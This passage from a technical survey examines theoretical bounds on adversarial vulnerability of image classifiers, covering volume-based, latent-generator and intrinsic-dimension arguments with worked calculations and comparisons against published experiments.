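The same formula holds when the adversary has a limit per pixel, but it is nearly useless in that case. Suppose a class covers the whole cube evenly and the classifier gives its label to half of the cube. Half of the class is then misclassified before any attack, and a common budget of 8/255 per pixel raises the share guaranteed to be misclassified or open to attack only from 50 to 53 percent. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets do expand almost this slowly, so no general bound could be much stronger.

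### Thickening the manifold

As on the sphere, the theorem guarantees nothing for a class that lies exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, because U is then infinite. One pixel that is constant across the class is enough to make U infinite, and in MNIST the corner pixels are black in every digit.

Shafahi and colleagues anticipated the objection. They thicken the manifold by adding uniform random noise to each pixel, up to some small limit, and then look for adversarial examples of the noisy images. The thickened class has positive volume, so U is finite. They also point out that some attacks and training methods already begin with such a small random step.

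U may be finite and still be enormous. Suppose that 26 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values range freely, in line with the nearest-neighbour estimate of its dimension. Noise of up to 8/255 spreads each of the other 3,046 values over a band of width 16/255. If the class fills this slab evenly, its volume is (16/255)^3046, and

ln U = 3,046 × ln(255/16) ≈ 8,433.

The guarantee stays at zero until ε reaches about 51.8, then rises to 99 percent within another 0.02. The cube's diagonal is 55.4, and two random points in it are typically 22.6 apart, so a perturbation of 51.8 could turn almost any picture into almost any other.

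The next table gives the smallest ε at which the theorem guarantees anything, for bands of different widths.

| Width of the band | 26 free pixel values | 500 free pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| 16/255 | 51.8 | 47.6 |
| 64/255 | 36.6 | 33.6 |
| 128/255 | 25.8 | 23.7 |

Raising the number of free values from 26 to 500 lowers the required ε by only 8 percent, whereas making the band four times as wide lowers it by 29 percent. The uncertainty about intrinsic dimension therefore matters little here compared with how far the images extend in the thousands of directions in which they hardly vary. With a band of one grey level, the required ε is longer than the cube's diagonal, so the theorem can never apply. Even with noise that shifts pixels by up to a quarter of their range, the required ε exceeds the distance between two random points.

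Real manifolds are curved and may extend further in their free directions than a single pixel can, but this makes little difference. Stretching all 26 free directions tenfold would lower ln U by only 60, out of 8,433.

An empty bound doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, but one is easy to describe for this slab. Suppose the bands lie at mid-grey, the position closest to the rest of the cube. The points within distance 14 of the slab then fill about 0.02 percent of the cube. A classifier that labels all of them c meets the theorem's condition, and no member of the class has an adversarial example closer than 14. Changing every pixel by about a quarter of its range moves an image that far. The cube has enough volume for ten such classes with margins of 14, but whether the margins overlap depends on how far apart the classes are, which U doesn't measure.

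### Small volume and separation

Pal and colleagues turned both considerations into theorems. They call a class concentrated if some set holding at least 1 − δ of its probability has volume at most C·exp(−nε), where C is a constant. Pal, Vidal and Sulam renamed the property *localized* in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

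Data can become more localized without any change in concentration of measure. Suppose the data are spread evenly over a small cube of side a inside the pixel cube. The small cube's volume is aⁿ, so the data become more localized as a shrinks. But if we measure an attack by the number of pixels it changes, concentration of measure is the same for every a.

Their first theorem shows that if some classifier has an error of at most δ against all perturbations of size ε, at least one class must be localized. If the classes are equally common, all of them must be, though with a larger δ. The proof uses the region A where the classifier returns a given label. The safe points are those in A that are at least ε from its edge. For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result about the volume of expanded sets, limits the volume of the safe points to at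 most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A. With ε = 0.1 and MNIST's n = 784 pixels, this factor is about 10⁻³⁶.

The exponential factor follows from Pal and colleagues' assumption that no permitted perturbation takes an image out of the ball. All the data must then lie within 1 − ε of the centre, and a ball of that radius has only (1 − ε)ⁿ of the full volume. The data are therefore localized at this rate whether or not a robust classifier exists. The theorem adds only that the constant C can be the volume of A instead of the volume of the whole ball.

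The cube theorem's proof gives a necessary condition for robustness that does not require this assumption. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to a class, any share of that class that is safe at distance ε must fit into a volume of exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

Their second theorem gives a sufficient condition for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k containing at least 1 − δ of the class's probability, and that at most γ of the class's probability lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an error of at most δ + γ against perturbations of size up to ε. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, unless the point is also within ε of another class's set. An image in S_k that is more than 2ε from the other sets therefore keeps its label after any change of up to ε. The proof relies on the separation between the sets and never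 uses their volume. Small volume only prevents the concentration theorems from ruling out such a classifier.

One of their examples, on a sphere in 100-dimensional space, isolates the effect of density. The classifier's decision boundary is the equator. Points in the first class lie in the northern hemisphere, and their angles from the pole are uniformly distributed, so far more of them are near the pole than if they were spread evenly over the surface. Points in the second class are spread evenly over the surface of the southern hemisphere. Both classes have 99 dimensions, but a perturbation of 0.1 can move 6 percent of the first class across the boundary, compared with 68 percent of the second.

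A flat example is less encouraging, because being thin in one direction protects the classes only against perturbations that are tiny compared with the cube. In a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, the first class lies in a thin band around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and the second class lies in a thin band around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. The error of Pal and colleagues' classifier is at most 2ε plus half the width of the band, for any n. With a width of 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this bound is 10.5 percent. But every point in one class is within distance 1 of the other class's plane, while the diagonal of the cube is 2√n.

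### Can a classifier make use of this structure?

To build a working classifier, Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies near a flat, low-dimensional subspace. The classifier reconstructs a picture from a few training images and returns their most common label. It selects the same training images for every point in a polyhedron around the picture, so changes within the polyhedron, some of them large, cannot alter the label.

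They compared the subspace classifier with *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, on MNIST digits scaled to length 1. Smoothing could certify fewer than a tenth of the digits at ε = 0.06. Attacks restricted to the polyhedra pushed smoothing's actual accuracy below 10 percent at about ε = 0.4, where the subspace classifier still recognised most digits. This test favours the subspace classifier, because its labels cannot change inside the polyhedra. An unrestricted attack found adversarial examples for it outside them.

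The 2024 paper does the same for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. Its classifier surrounds training images with boxes that set a range for each pixel, and assigns an image to the box whose ranges it violates in the fewest pixels. For half of the MNIST test digits, the label is provably correct after changes to any 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method. On Fashion-MNIST, it is 22 pixels compared with 16. Pal and colleagues found such boxes hard to learn for more complicated datasets.

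None of this shows that photographs satisfy the separation condition. Pal and colleagues argue that they do, since a small change to a picture of a dog doesn't make it look like a cat to a person. They also applied their second theorem to the CIFAR-10 test set, treating its 10,000 images as the only ones that exist. A finite set of distinct images has no volume and always has gaps between the images, so a robust classifier for it must exist, but we can infer little from this about new photographs.

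In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) objected that nobody can find the sets S_k for real data or check their properties. They replaced pixel space with the output of a pretrained network, adjusted so that each class roughly forms a Gaussian cloud. The sets are then ellipsoids with known formulas. They reported certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.5 percent at ε = 0.25, 78.2 percent at 0.5 and 40.5 percent at 1.0.

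These certificates don't fully prove robustness, because they depend on how fast the network's output can change near each picture, which Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate by sampling rather than prove. The theorem also subtracts √(K/2) from the certified accuracy, where K is the relative entropy between the real outputs and the fitted Gaussians. A K of 0.02 lowers that accuracy by ten percentage points, and a K of 2 would cancel the guarantee.

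Their comparison with earlier methods does yield a lower limit on U that requires no estimate of volume. One of those methods, DensePure, removes noise with a diffusion model and certified 42.2 percent of ImageNet test pictures against perturbations of ε = 2, with high statistical confidence. By the cube theorem, a safe share s requires

U ≥ s·2πε·exp(πε²).

For s = 0.422 and ε = 2, at least one ImageNet class must have a U of 1.5 million or more. That is far smaller than the slab's e^8433, but it still means the class is far from evenly spread over the cube.

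### Enlarged digits

Enlarging images without changing their content is a way to test whether extra pixels make them fundamentally easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues did this with "big MNIST", in which each pixel of a digit becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that the limits on robustness scale with the picture. If every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for at least a share p of the images, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and the reverse also holds.

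For the first direction, any classifier for large digits can also classify small ones if they are enlarged first. By assumption, perturbations of size ε fool this combined classifier on a share p of the small digits. Enlargement repeats each pixel change b² times, which multiplies the perturbation's Euclidean length by b, so perturbations of size bε fool the large-digit classifier on the same share. For the reverse direction, a classifier for small digits can classify large ones if they are first shrunk by averaging each block of pixels. Averaging reduces a perturbation of length bε to one of length at most ε.

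A digit of 56 × 56 pixels has four times as many dimensions as the original and twice the Euclidean length, so the limit is unchanged relative to the picture. In terms of their cube theorem, Shafahi and colleagues explain that U grows exactly as fast as the exponential term shrinks. Strictly speaking, the theorem no longer applies when pixels are exact copies of each other, because U is then infinite, but the argument from enlarging and averaging still holds.

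The networks followed the theorem's scaling rule only after *adversarial training*, in which a network also learns from adversarial examples. The curve of success rate against ε for 112 × 112 digits was then twice as wide as the one for 56 × 56, which was twice as wide as the one for 28 × 28. After ordinary training, the networks for large digits were far easier to fool than the network for the original ones, so their extra fragility came from their training and not from the number of pixels.

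Shafahi and colleagues then kept the number of dimensions nearly constant and changed the content. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to a lower U, since neighbouring pixels are less alike in photographs than in enlarged digits.

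They did not measure U, however. CIFAR-10 is also a harder task even without an adversary, so its networks may be further from the best possible ones. Still, the comparison shows that pixel count can't explain the difference.

### How much volume do image classes fill?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried to measure the volume directly, using photographs at several resolutions. Unlike enlarged digits, these pictures gain real detail as the resolution rises. They built three datasets by shrinking larger pictures:

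- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, with 300 pictures each.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes, with 500 pictures each.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

They ran principal component analysis on each class and drew the smallest box that is aligned with the resulting directions and contains every picture. The exponent

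λ = −ln(volume of the box)/n

measures how small the box is. The average side of the box, in the geometric sense, has length e^(−λ). If the volume shrinks exponentially with n, λ stays constant, and if it shrinks even faster, λ rises.

A box around a few hundred pictures in thousands of dimensions has zero volume, because the pictures don't extend in every direction. The researchers therefore made 36 to 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it, which gave at least 30,000 pictures per class. They used resolutions of at most 96 × 96 so that there were more pictures than dimensions.

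The table gives λ averaged over the classes. The last two columns give the smallest root-mean-square change per pixel value, as a fraction of the full range, for which the cube theorem guarantees anything.

| Dataset | λ at 32 × 32 | λ at 48 × 48 | λ at 64 × 64 | λ at 96 × 96 | Change needed, 32 × 32 | Change needed, 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
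| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

The last columns follow from the corrected theorem. A class inside a box of volume exp(−nλ) has a U of at least exp(nλ). A root-mean-square change of r per pixel value has a Euclidean length of r√n, so the guarantee is at best

1 − exp(−n(πr² − λ))/(2πr√n).

The formula becomes positive only when r is close to √(λ/π). For VegSeed, that means changing every pixel value by half of its full range at 32 × 32, and by nearly all of it at 96 × 96. By comparison, two images of random noise differ by only 0.41. Real attacks succeed with mean squared errors of about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, or changes of 1 to 0.1 percent, where the formula is negative. If λ for VegSeed continued to rise at the same rate, it would pass π at a resolution slightly above 100 × 100, and the theorem would then require a perturbation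 longer than the diagonal of the cube.

### Can we trust the volume estimates?

The values of λ depend heavily on the altered copies. The 300 original pictures in a VegSeed class vary in at most 299 directions. All the extent in the remaining directions comes from the alterations, which account for 2,773 directions at 32 × 32 pixels and 27,349 out of 27,648 at 96 × 96. For most directions, λ therefore measures how much the chosen rotations, crops and compression change a picture, which may have little to do with how seeds differ from one another. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues acknowledge that they used the copies to make the calculation possible, not to reproduce a class's true distribution.

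Sample size also biases the trend. With 30,000 pictures in 27,648 dimensions, a sample is much flatter in its thinnest directions than the distribution it comes from. Even for independent Gaussian pictures with the same spread at every resolution, this would raise λ by nearly 0.4 between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96. The measured rise is 2.1 for VegSeed and about 1.4 for the other two datasets, so the bias explains only part of it. However, altered copies of the same picture are far from independent, which could make the bias larger.

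The box introduces an error in the opposite direction, because it must contain every outlier and its corners are mostly empty. For 30,000 points from a Gaussian cloud, the box has about 2ⁿ times the volume of the ellipsoid that holds the cloud, which lowers λ by about 0.7.

No plausible correction would make the bound informative. At these resolutions, the theorem guarantees something for changes of 1 percent only if λ is below 0.001, and the smallest class average is 0.80. That the cube theorem is vacuous for these images is therefore much more certain than any particular value of λ.

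The rise in λ also doesn't mean the classes become easier to defend at higher resolution. Enlarged digits have no volume, so their λ is infinite, but relative to picture size they have exactly the same limits on robustness as the original digits. In photographs, the volume shrinks for much the same reason, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as the resolution rises.

### Attacks on 192 networks

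Since the theorem gave no usable prediction, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned to experiments. They trained four kinds of image classifier at 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. Each had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that first cleaned the input, either by JPEG compression or with a denoising network. This gave 192 networks across the three datasets. For every picture a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool it. They then recorded the mean squared error that was enough to fool the network on 90 percent of those pictures.

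The table shows the results for the most robust network in each setting, converted to root-mean-square change per pixel value, with the Euclidean distance in brackets.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 2.6% (2.9) | 1.0% (2.2) | 0.86% (3.8) | 0.66% (4.6) |
| Food-30 | 1.8% (2.0) | 1.2% (2.7) | 0.93% (4.1) | 0.75% (5.2) |
| ResynthDB | 0.84% (0.9) | 0.61% (1.4) | 0.25% (1.1) | 0.18% (1.2) |

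Attacks became less visible in all three datasets as the resolution rose. The mean squared error fell by a factor of about 6 for Food-30, 15 for VegSeed and over 20 for ResynthDB. The Euclidean distances did not fall overall, and they rose for the two sets of photographs. Higher-resolution images were therefore easier to attack as measured by the change per pixel, but not by the total length of the perturbation.

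The two theories imply different scaling. With a fixed U, the cube theorem gives the same Euclidean distance at every resolution, so the mean squared error should fall by a factor of 39, the same factor by which the number of pixels grows. If the pictures behaved like enlarged digits and the networks were as robust as possible, the error should not fall at all. The measured factors lie between 1 and 39.

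Part of the trend may come from the adversarial training of the most robust networks, in which the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If each step has a Euclidean length of 0.01, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2. That is a change of 1.8 percent per pixel value at 64 × 64 but only 0.3 percent at 400 × 400. This can't be the whole explanation, because networks without adversarial training show a similar decline. For example, the mean squared error for the ordinary ResNet-50 network on Food-30 fell by a factor of 8.

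The number of inputs to the network doesn't fully explain this either. One of the four classifiers uses CLIP, a pretrained image network that receives a 224 × 224 picture whatever the original resolution. On VegSeed, the mean squared error needed to fool the ordinary version of this classifier still fell by a factor of ten as the original resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied *targeted* attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. They extended the cube theorem to these attacks by expanding the region of the desired label until it covers half of the cube. If that region fills at least a thousandth of the cube, the expansion adds a Euclidean distance of at most 1.5, which becomes negligible relative to the cube's diagonal as n grows. The extended theorem contains the same U and is equally uninformative for real images. In the experiments,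 the mean squared error for a targeted attack on Food-30 was 3.6 times that of an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. For ResynthDB, the ratio fell from 3.5 to 2.3 and then rose to 3.9.

The averaging argument for enlarged digits works for any picture, so it partly answers the open question of whether the data or the networks cause the growing vulnerability. A classifier for 256 × 256 pictures can average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a network for 64 × 64 pictures. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation, so the combination is at least as hard to fool as the small network. The combination would lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the small network would need retraining because the researchers shrank their pictures by interpolation, not averaging. But if the retrained network were as robust as their best 64 × 64 network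 for VegSeed, fooling the combination would take about nine times the mean squared error that fooled their best 256 × 256 network.

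## What do bounds written in latent or local dimension guarantee?

The cube theorem fails for photographs because they fill almost none of the cube's volume. Fawzi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a smooth function g, such as a trained image generator, produces every picture g(z) from a *latent vector* z of d independent Gaussian numbers. The pictures then lie on a surface with at most d dimensions, and the pixel count doesn't appear in the bound.

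### A bound proved in latent space

The smoothness of g is described by its *modulus of continuity* ω. If two latent vectors are a distance t apart, their pictures are at most ω(t) apart. Suppose a classifier gives no label to more than half of the generated pictures. Then the share of pictures that have another generated picture with a different label within distance η is at least

1 − √(π/2)·exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2),

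where ω⁻¹(η) is the length of a latent step that changes the picture by at most η.

The proof applies Gaussian isoperimetry to the latent vectors:

1. Let pᵢ be the share of pictures with label i. The latent vectors of all other labels form a region of probability 1 − pᵢ, which is at least one half.
2. Expanded by t = ω⁻¹(η), this region has a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + t).
3. Subtracting 1 − pᵢ leaves the pictures with label i whose latent vectors are within t of another label. Each of them is within η of a picture with that other label.
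4. Adding up the labels gives the sharpest form of the theorem, Σ [Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) + t) − (1 − pᵢ)]. When no pᵢ exceeds one half, each term is at least pᵢ·(1 − √(π/2)·exp(−t²/2)), and the pᵢ add up to 1.

In the simplest case, changing the latent vector by a distance t changes the generated image by at most L·t, so ω(t) = L·t, where L is the generator's *Lipschitz constant*. A 99 percent guarantee then needs a perturbation of about 3.1L, for any d. The sum in step 4 lowers this to 2.6L for two equally common labels, 1.8L for ten and 1.2L for a thousand.

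### Does the latent dimension matter?

The dimension matters only when we compare 3.1L with the size of a picture. A latent vector typically has length √d. If the norm of a picture (the length of its vector of pixel values) is about L√d, the 99 percent guarantee requires a perturbation of 0.86 times the norm at d = 13, 0.47 times at d = 43 and 0.31 times at d = 100. On this assumption, the bound is nearly useless for low-dimensional data.

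But real generators need not scale this way. If a generator is given a thousand extra latent variables that it ignores, d rises by a thousand, while the pictures, L and the guarantee stay the same. A diffusion model run without randomness after its starting noise is a practical example, since its latent vector has as many entries as the picture has pixel values, even if the pictures vary in only a few directions.

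For a linear generator, L² is the largest variance in any direction. The calculation is then the same as in the Gaussian case, where the guarantee depends on the effective rank, not d.

Gaps between classes weaken the guarantee even more. Suppose a dataset has two equally common kinds of picture, at least a distance γ apart, and only 1 percent of the generator's pictures fall in between. A continuous generator has to cross the gap within a thin slice of latent space, and Gaussian isoperimetry implies that L is at least 40γ. The 99 percent guarantee then holds only for perturbations more than a hundred times as large as the gap, in any dimension.

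Fawzi and colleagues also apply the theorem to human vision. If small changes to pictures don't fool people, then no smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images. They conclude that realistic models should be low-dimensional and not smooth. In a review published by NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, a reviewer called its conclusions about the dependence on d "unclear or possibly incorrect". The generator with unused latent numbers shows that d alone doesn't determine how robust a classifier can be.

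The latent dimension d does matter for a classifier with badly placed borders. Fawzi and colleagues divide latent space into unit cubes whose labels alternate like a checkerboard. At least a fraction 1 − (1 − t)^d of images then lie within latent distance t of the other label. For t = 0.1, that fraction is 75 percent at d = 13 and 99 percent at d = 43. With a single flat border through the centre, the fraction within that distance is 8 percent at any d. A flat border reaches the theorem's limit exactly, so the theorem describes the best possible classifier, whose robustness does not improve when d is lower.

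### The limits for house numbers and small photographs

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the bound for two DCGANs, an early type of convolutional image generator, trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10, both with d = 100. The table gives the size of change that is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the pictures. Latent steps are given as a percentage of the typical latent length, and picture changes as a percentage of the typical picture norm. An in-distribution change must result in another picture that the generator can produce, while an unconstrained change can result in any point in pixel space.

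| Dataset and classifier | Error rate | Latent step | In-distribution change | Unconstrained change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN, two-layer LeNet | 11% | 0.61% | 3.3% | 0.39% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.61% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, theoretical limit | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.023% |
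| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The latent limit is the same for both datasets because it depends only on d and the shares of the labels. If picture norms were L√d, the limit on picture changes would also be 1.6 percent. It is 36 percent for SVHN and 10 percent for CIFAR-10, so both generators are much steeper than that scaling assumes. With d fixed at 100, the 3.6-fold difference between these two limits can only come from the generators' smoothness relative to the size of their pictures. Some of the excess over 1.6 percent may come from the estimation, in which the researchers required smoothness for most latent vectors and deducted the exceptions from the guarantee.

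The networks' robustness falls short of the best possible by a factor of 2.4 to 6.4 in latent space, 11 to 21 for in-distribution image changes, and 26 to 500 for unconstrained changes. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that much of the difference between the latent and in-distribution results comes from a conservative smoothness estimate, since a generator may be steep in only a few directions.

These limits guarantee success for only a quarter of the images. With ten equally common labels, guaranteeing success for 99 percent of them requires a latent step about 11 times as long. If the generators were equally steep over that distance, the required change would exceed the norm of a typical image on both datasets.

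These bounds apply to generated pictures. To cover real ones, Fawzi and colleagues add a term W, the minimum average distance pictures must be moved to turn the generator's distribution into the real one. With ten equally common labels and a generator with Lipschitz constant L, the average distance from a real picture to a different label is at most 0.47L + W. W is at least the average distance from a real photograph to the closest picture the generator can make, so a poor generator can't yield a tight bound. Fawzi and colleagues don't estimate W for either dataset.

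The same argument predicts that attacks transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share s of the pictures, and no label is too common, a single perturbation fools both on at least the share of pictures that the theorem guarantees for one, minus 2s. But the perturbation has to be as large as before, so this doesn't explain why very small perturbations transfer.

### How far apart can on-manifold and off-manifold robustness be?

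Fawzi and colleagues define r_in as the size of the smallest in-distribution change that alters a classifier's label for an image, and r_unc as the size of the smallest such change without that restriction. Every in-distribution change is also allowed in the unrestricted case, so r_unc is never larger than r_in. Any upper bound on r_in is therefore also an upper bound on r_unc, the ordinary measure of robustness.

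Conversely, any classifier can be modified so that its unconstrained robustness is at least half of its in-distribution robustness, r_in. The modified classifier replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make and labels that image. Suppose an adversary changes the label of a generated image x by moving it to x′. The image that replaces x′ is no farther from x′ than x is, so by the triangle inequality its distance from x is at most twice the distance from x to x′. It has a different label from x, so it is also at least r_in away from x. The adversary has therefore moved x by at least r_in/2.

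An unmodified classifier lacks this protection. For the ordinary Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the in-distribution distance in the table is 30 times the unconstrained one. Adversarial training reduces the ratio to about 4. The ratio for ResNet-101 on SVHN is 2.2. So most of the Wide ResNet's fragility is to perturbations that leave the manifold, and no theorem shows that this fragility is unavoidable.

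The repair requires finding the nearest generated picture, which is a difficult search through latent space. The factor of two also holds only if the unperturbed picture lies exactly on the generator's surface, and real photographs generally don't. Even so, the result rules out high codimension alone as an explanation of the fragility, because the number of directions leading off the manifold doesn't by itself limit robustness to less than half of what is possible on the manifold.

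### One generator per class

A single generator has to produce all the pictures between one class and the next, including many that nobody could label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, give each class its own generator, so gaps between classes no longer make L large. They also switch to the error region definition. Let class i have share pᵢ, error rate eᵢ and Lipschitz constant Lᵢ. The share of pictures that are misclassified or within ε of an error is then at least

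Σ pᵢ·Φ(Φ⁻¹(eᵢ) + ε/Lᵢ) − δ.

The generators only need to stay within the limit Lᵢ for latent steps up to a chosen length, and δ is the probability of drawing a latent vector near which they exceed it. The latent dimension does not appear in the bound.

Zhang and colleagues measured an L of 27 for handwritten digits with a single generator. With one generator per class, they got 7.8 for the digit 3 and 10.3 for the digit 4. For photographs, they used BigGAN on ten ImageNet classes, shrank its pictures to 32 × 32, and got values such as 10.4 for hartebeests and 14.5 for jeeps.

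They report that with L = 27, the bound of Fawzi and colleagues guarantees nothing for perturbations below 3. That is true of the simplified formula, which stays negative until ε is about 18. The sum over labels gives a tighter bound. With ten equally common labels and ε = 3, it guarantees that at least 18 percent of the pictures have a neighbour with a different label. But many of those pictures may be ambiguous between two digits, so a change of label would not be a mistake.

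The next table compares the new limit with the best accuracy under attack that Zhang and colleagues achieved by robust training. They trained and tested on generated images so that this accuracy would be comparable with the limit.

| Pictures | ε | Best measured accuracy under attack | Theoretical upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits | 2 | 83.5% | 97.8% |
| Digits | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
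| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 2 | 49.1% | 81.8% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

The limits assume an error rate of 1.5 percent for digits and 15 percent for photographs before any attack. At ε = 3, the theorem therefore guarantees about one percentage point of additional failures for digits and five for photographs. In the experiments, the attack raised the error rates of the robustly trained networks by far more than that.

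For photographs, the limit holds only for classifiers that misclassify at least 15 percent of the images in every class. If the same total number of errors instead covers all of one class and half of another, the limit at ε = 3 rises from 80 to about 84 percent.

The measured Lipschitz constants are also too low, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They took the steepest of 2,000 random latent steps around each of 1,000 latent vectors, and random steps in more than a hundred dimensions rarely point in the steepest direction. If a 120-dimensional generator were steep in only one direction, this method would measure only about a third of the true slope. The correct value of L is therefore larger, which makes the guarantee even weaker.

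The theorem's bound may be loose, so Zhang and colleagues also attacked their networks by searching latent space, which keeps every adversarial example on the manifold. The networks were much more robust to these than to unconstrained attacks, and for the photographs their accuracy came close to the theoretical limit.

One could in principle correct a classifier's mistakes off the manifold without changing its behaviour on the manifold, so the best achievable robustness is at least as high as any network's on-manifold robustness. But the search for on-manifold adversarial examples may have missed some, because the optimisation problem is hard and the search isn't guaranteed to solve it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the claimed inevitability of adversarial examples doesn't carry over to real image distributions. Their experiments support this for generated images, to the extent that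 the on-manifold attack is reliable.

### Can the generator's density give a better bound?

One Lipschitz constant is a crude summary of a generator that stretches latent space differently in different places. Krusinga, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models*, measured this stretching in order to find the probability density of pictures. If J is the matrix of g's derivatives at z, the density at the picture g(z) is

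p(z) / √det(JᵀJ).

The square root is the product of the generator's stretching factors in d perpendicular latent directions. Where the generator stretches latent space more, it spreads the same probability over a larger area, so the density is lower.

A generator trained on MNIST gave its highest densities to images of the digit 1, even when Krusinga and colleagues left all the 1s out of the training data. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 gave MNIST's 1s a higher density than it gave most CIFAR-10 photographs. Krusinga and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the 1s being well aligned and very similar to one another.

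These densities can't easily improve the vulnerability bounds. They measure probability per unit of d-dimensional area on the manifold, so they can't replace U, which measures probability per unit volume in the pixel cube. The latent-space bounds depend on the largest stretching factor, but the density depends on the product of all of them. With 100 latent numbers, reducing every factor by 10 percent raises the density almost 38,000-fold but improves the bound by only 10 percent.

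### A bound from the distances to neighbours

The bounds above depend on smoothness rather than dimension. *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016) gives a result that does depend on dimension, for a classifier that assigns each input the label of its nearest training example. The *local intrinsic dimensionality* ℓ is the dimension around an input x that the maximum-likelihood estimator measures.

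The adversary picks a training example z with the desired label, say the k-th nearest to x, and moves x straight towards it by a share δ of the distance. How far does x have to go before z becomes its nearest neighbour? If the examples are spread evenly around x, the ball around the new position that just reaches z has 1 − δ times the original radius. It holds about k·(1 − δ)^ℓ examples, and this falls to one when

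δ = 1 − k^(−1/ℓ).

The required share is small in high dimensions because the k-th neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. For large ℓ, the share is approximately ln(k)/ℓ, so it falls in proportion to 1/ℓ, faster than the 1/√ℓ rate on the sphere.

The theorem itself requires only that the local dimension changes continuously around x, and gives the larger value 1 − (2k)^(−2/ℓ). The proof places one ball around x and another around z, each containing half an example on average. A suitable ball around the new position fits inside their union, so it contains at most one example on average. The result applies in the limit of unlimited data, and only if the required share is below one half.

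A later paper, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), extends the analysis to search engines that return the most similar items, and covers attacks that push an item down the ranking as well as up. In *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, Furon (2020) gives that paper's threshold for moving an item from rank k to rank m as 1 − (m/k)^(1/ℓ). For m = 1, this matches the simple calculation above.

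Furon, a co-author of the earlier papers, shows that this threshold doesn't guarantee success. Distances to neighbours are random, so the required share is random too. With unlimited data, the share is distributed as 1 − B^(1/ℓ), where B is beta-distributed with parameters m and k − m. The threshold is enough to move an item from rank 100 to rank 1 in only 37 percent of cases, whatever the dimension. The table shows the share needed for a 99 percent success rate.

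| Local dimension ℓ | Simple threshold, k = 100 | 2016 theorem, k = 100 | Share needed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30% | no guarantee | 51% |
| 43 | 10% | 22% | 19% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 10% | 8.8% |
| 784 | 0.6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

For MNIST, replacing the pixel count with 13 dimensions raises the change needed from about 1 percent of the distance to the hundredth neighbour to about half of that distance. At 13 dimensions, the 2016 theorem gives no guarantee.

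Even the small values at high ℓ do not show that an adversary can easily cause a wrong label. The theorem holds k fixed while the dataset grows, so the k nearest examples get closer to x. Unless x lies on the border of its class, they all end up with the same label as x, and swapping one for another does not change the label. An adversary who wants a different label must reach an example whose rank by distance from x grows with the dataset. Amsaleg and colleagues conjecture that similar trends hold for deep neural networks, but their proof covers only the nearest-neighbour classifier.

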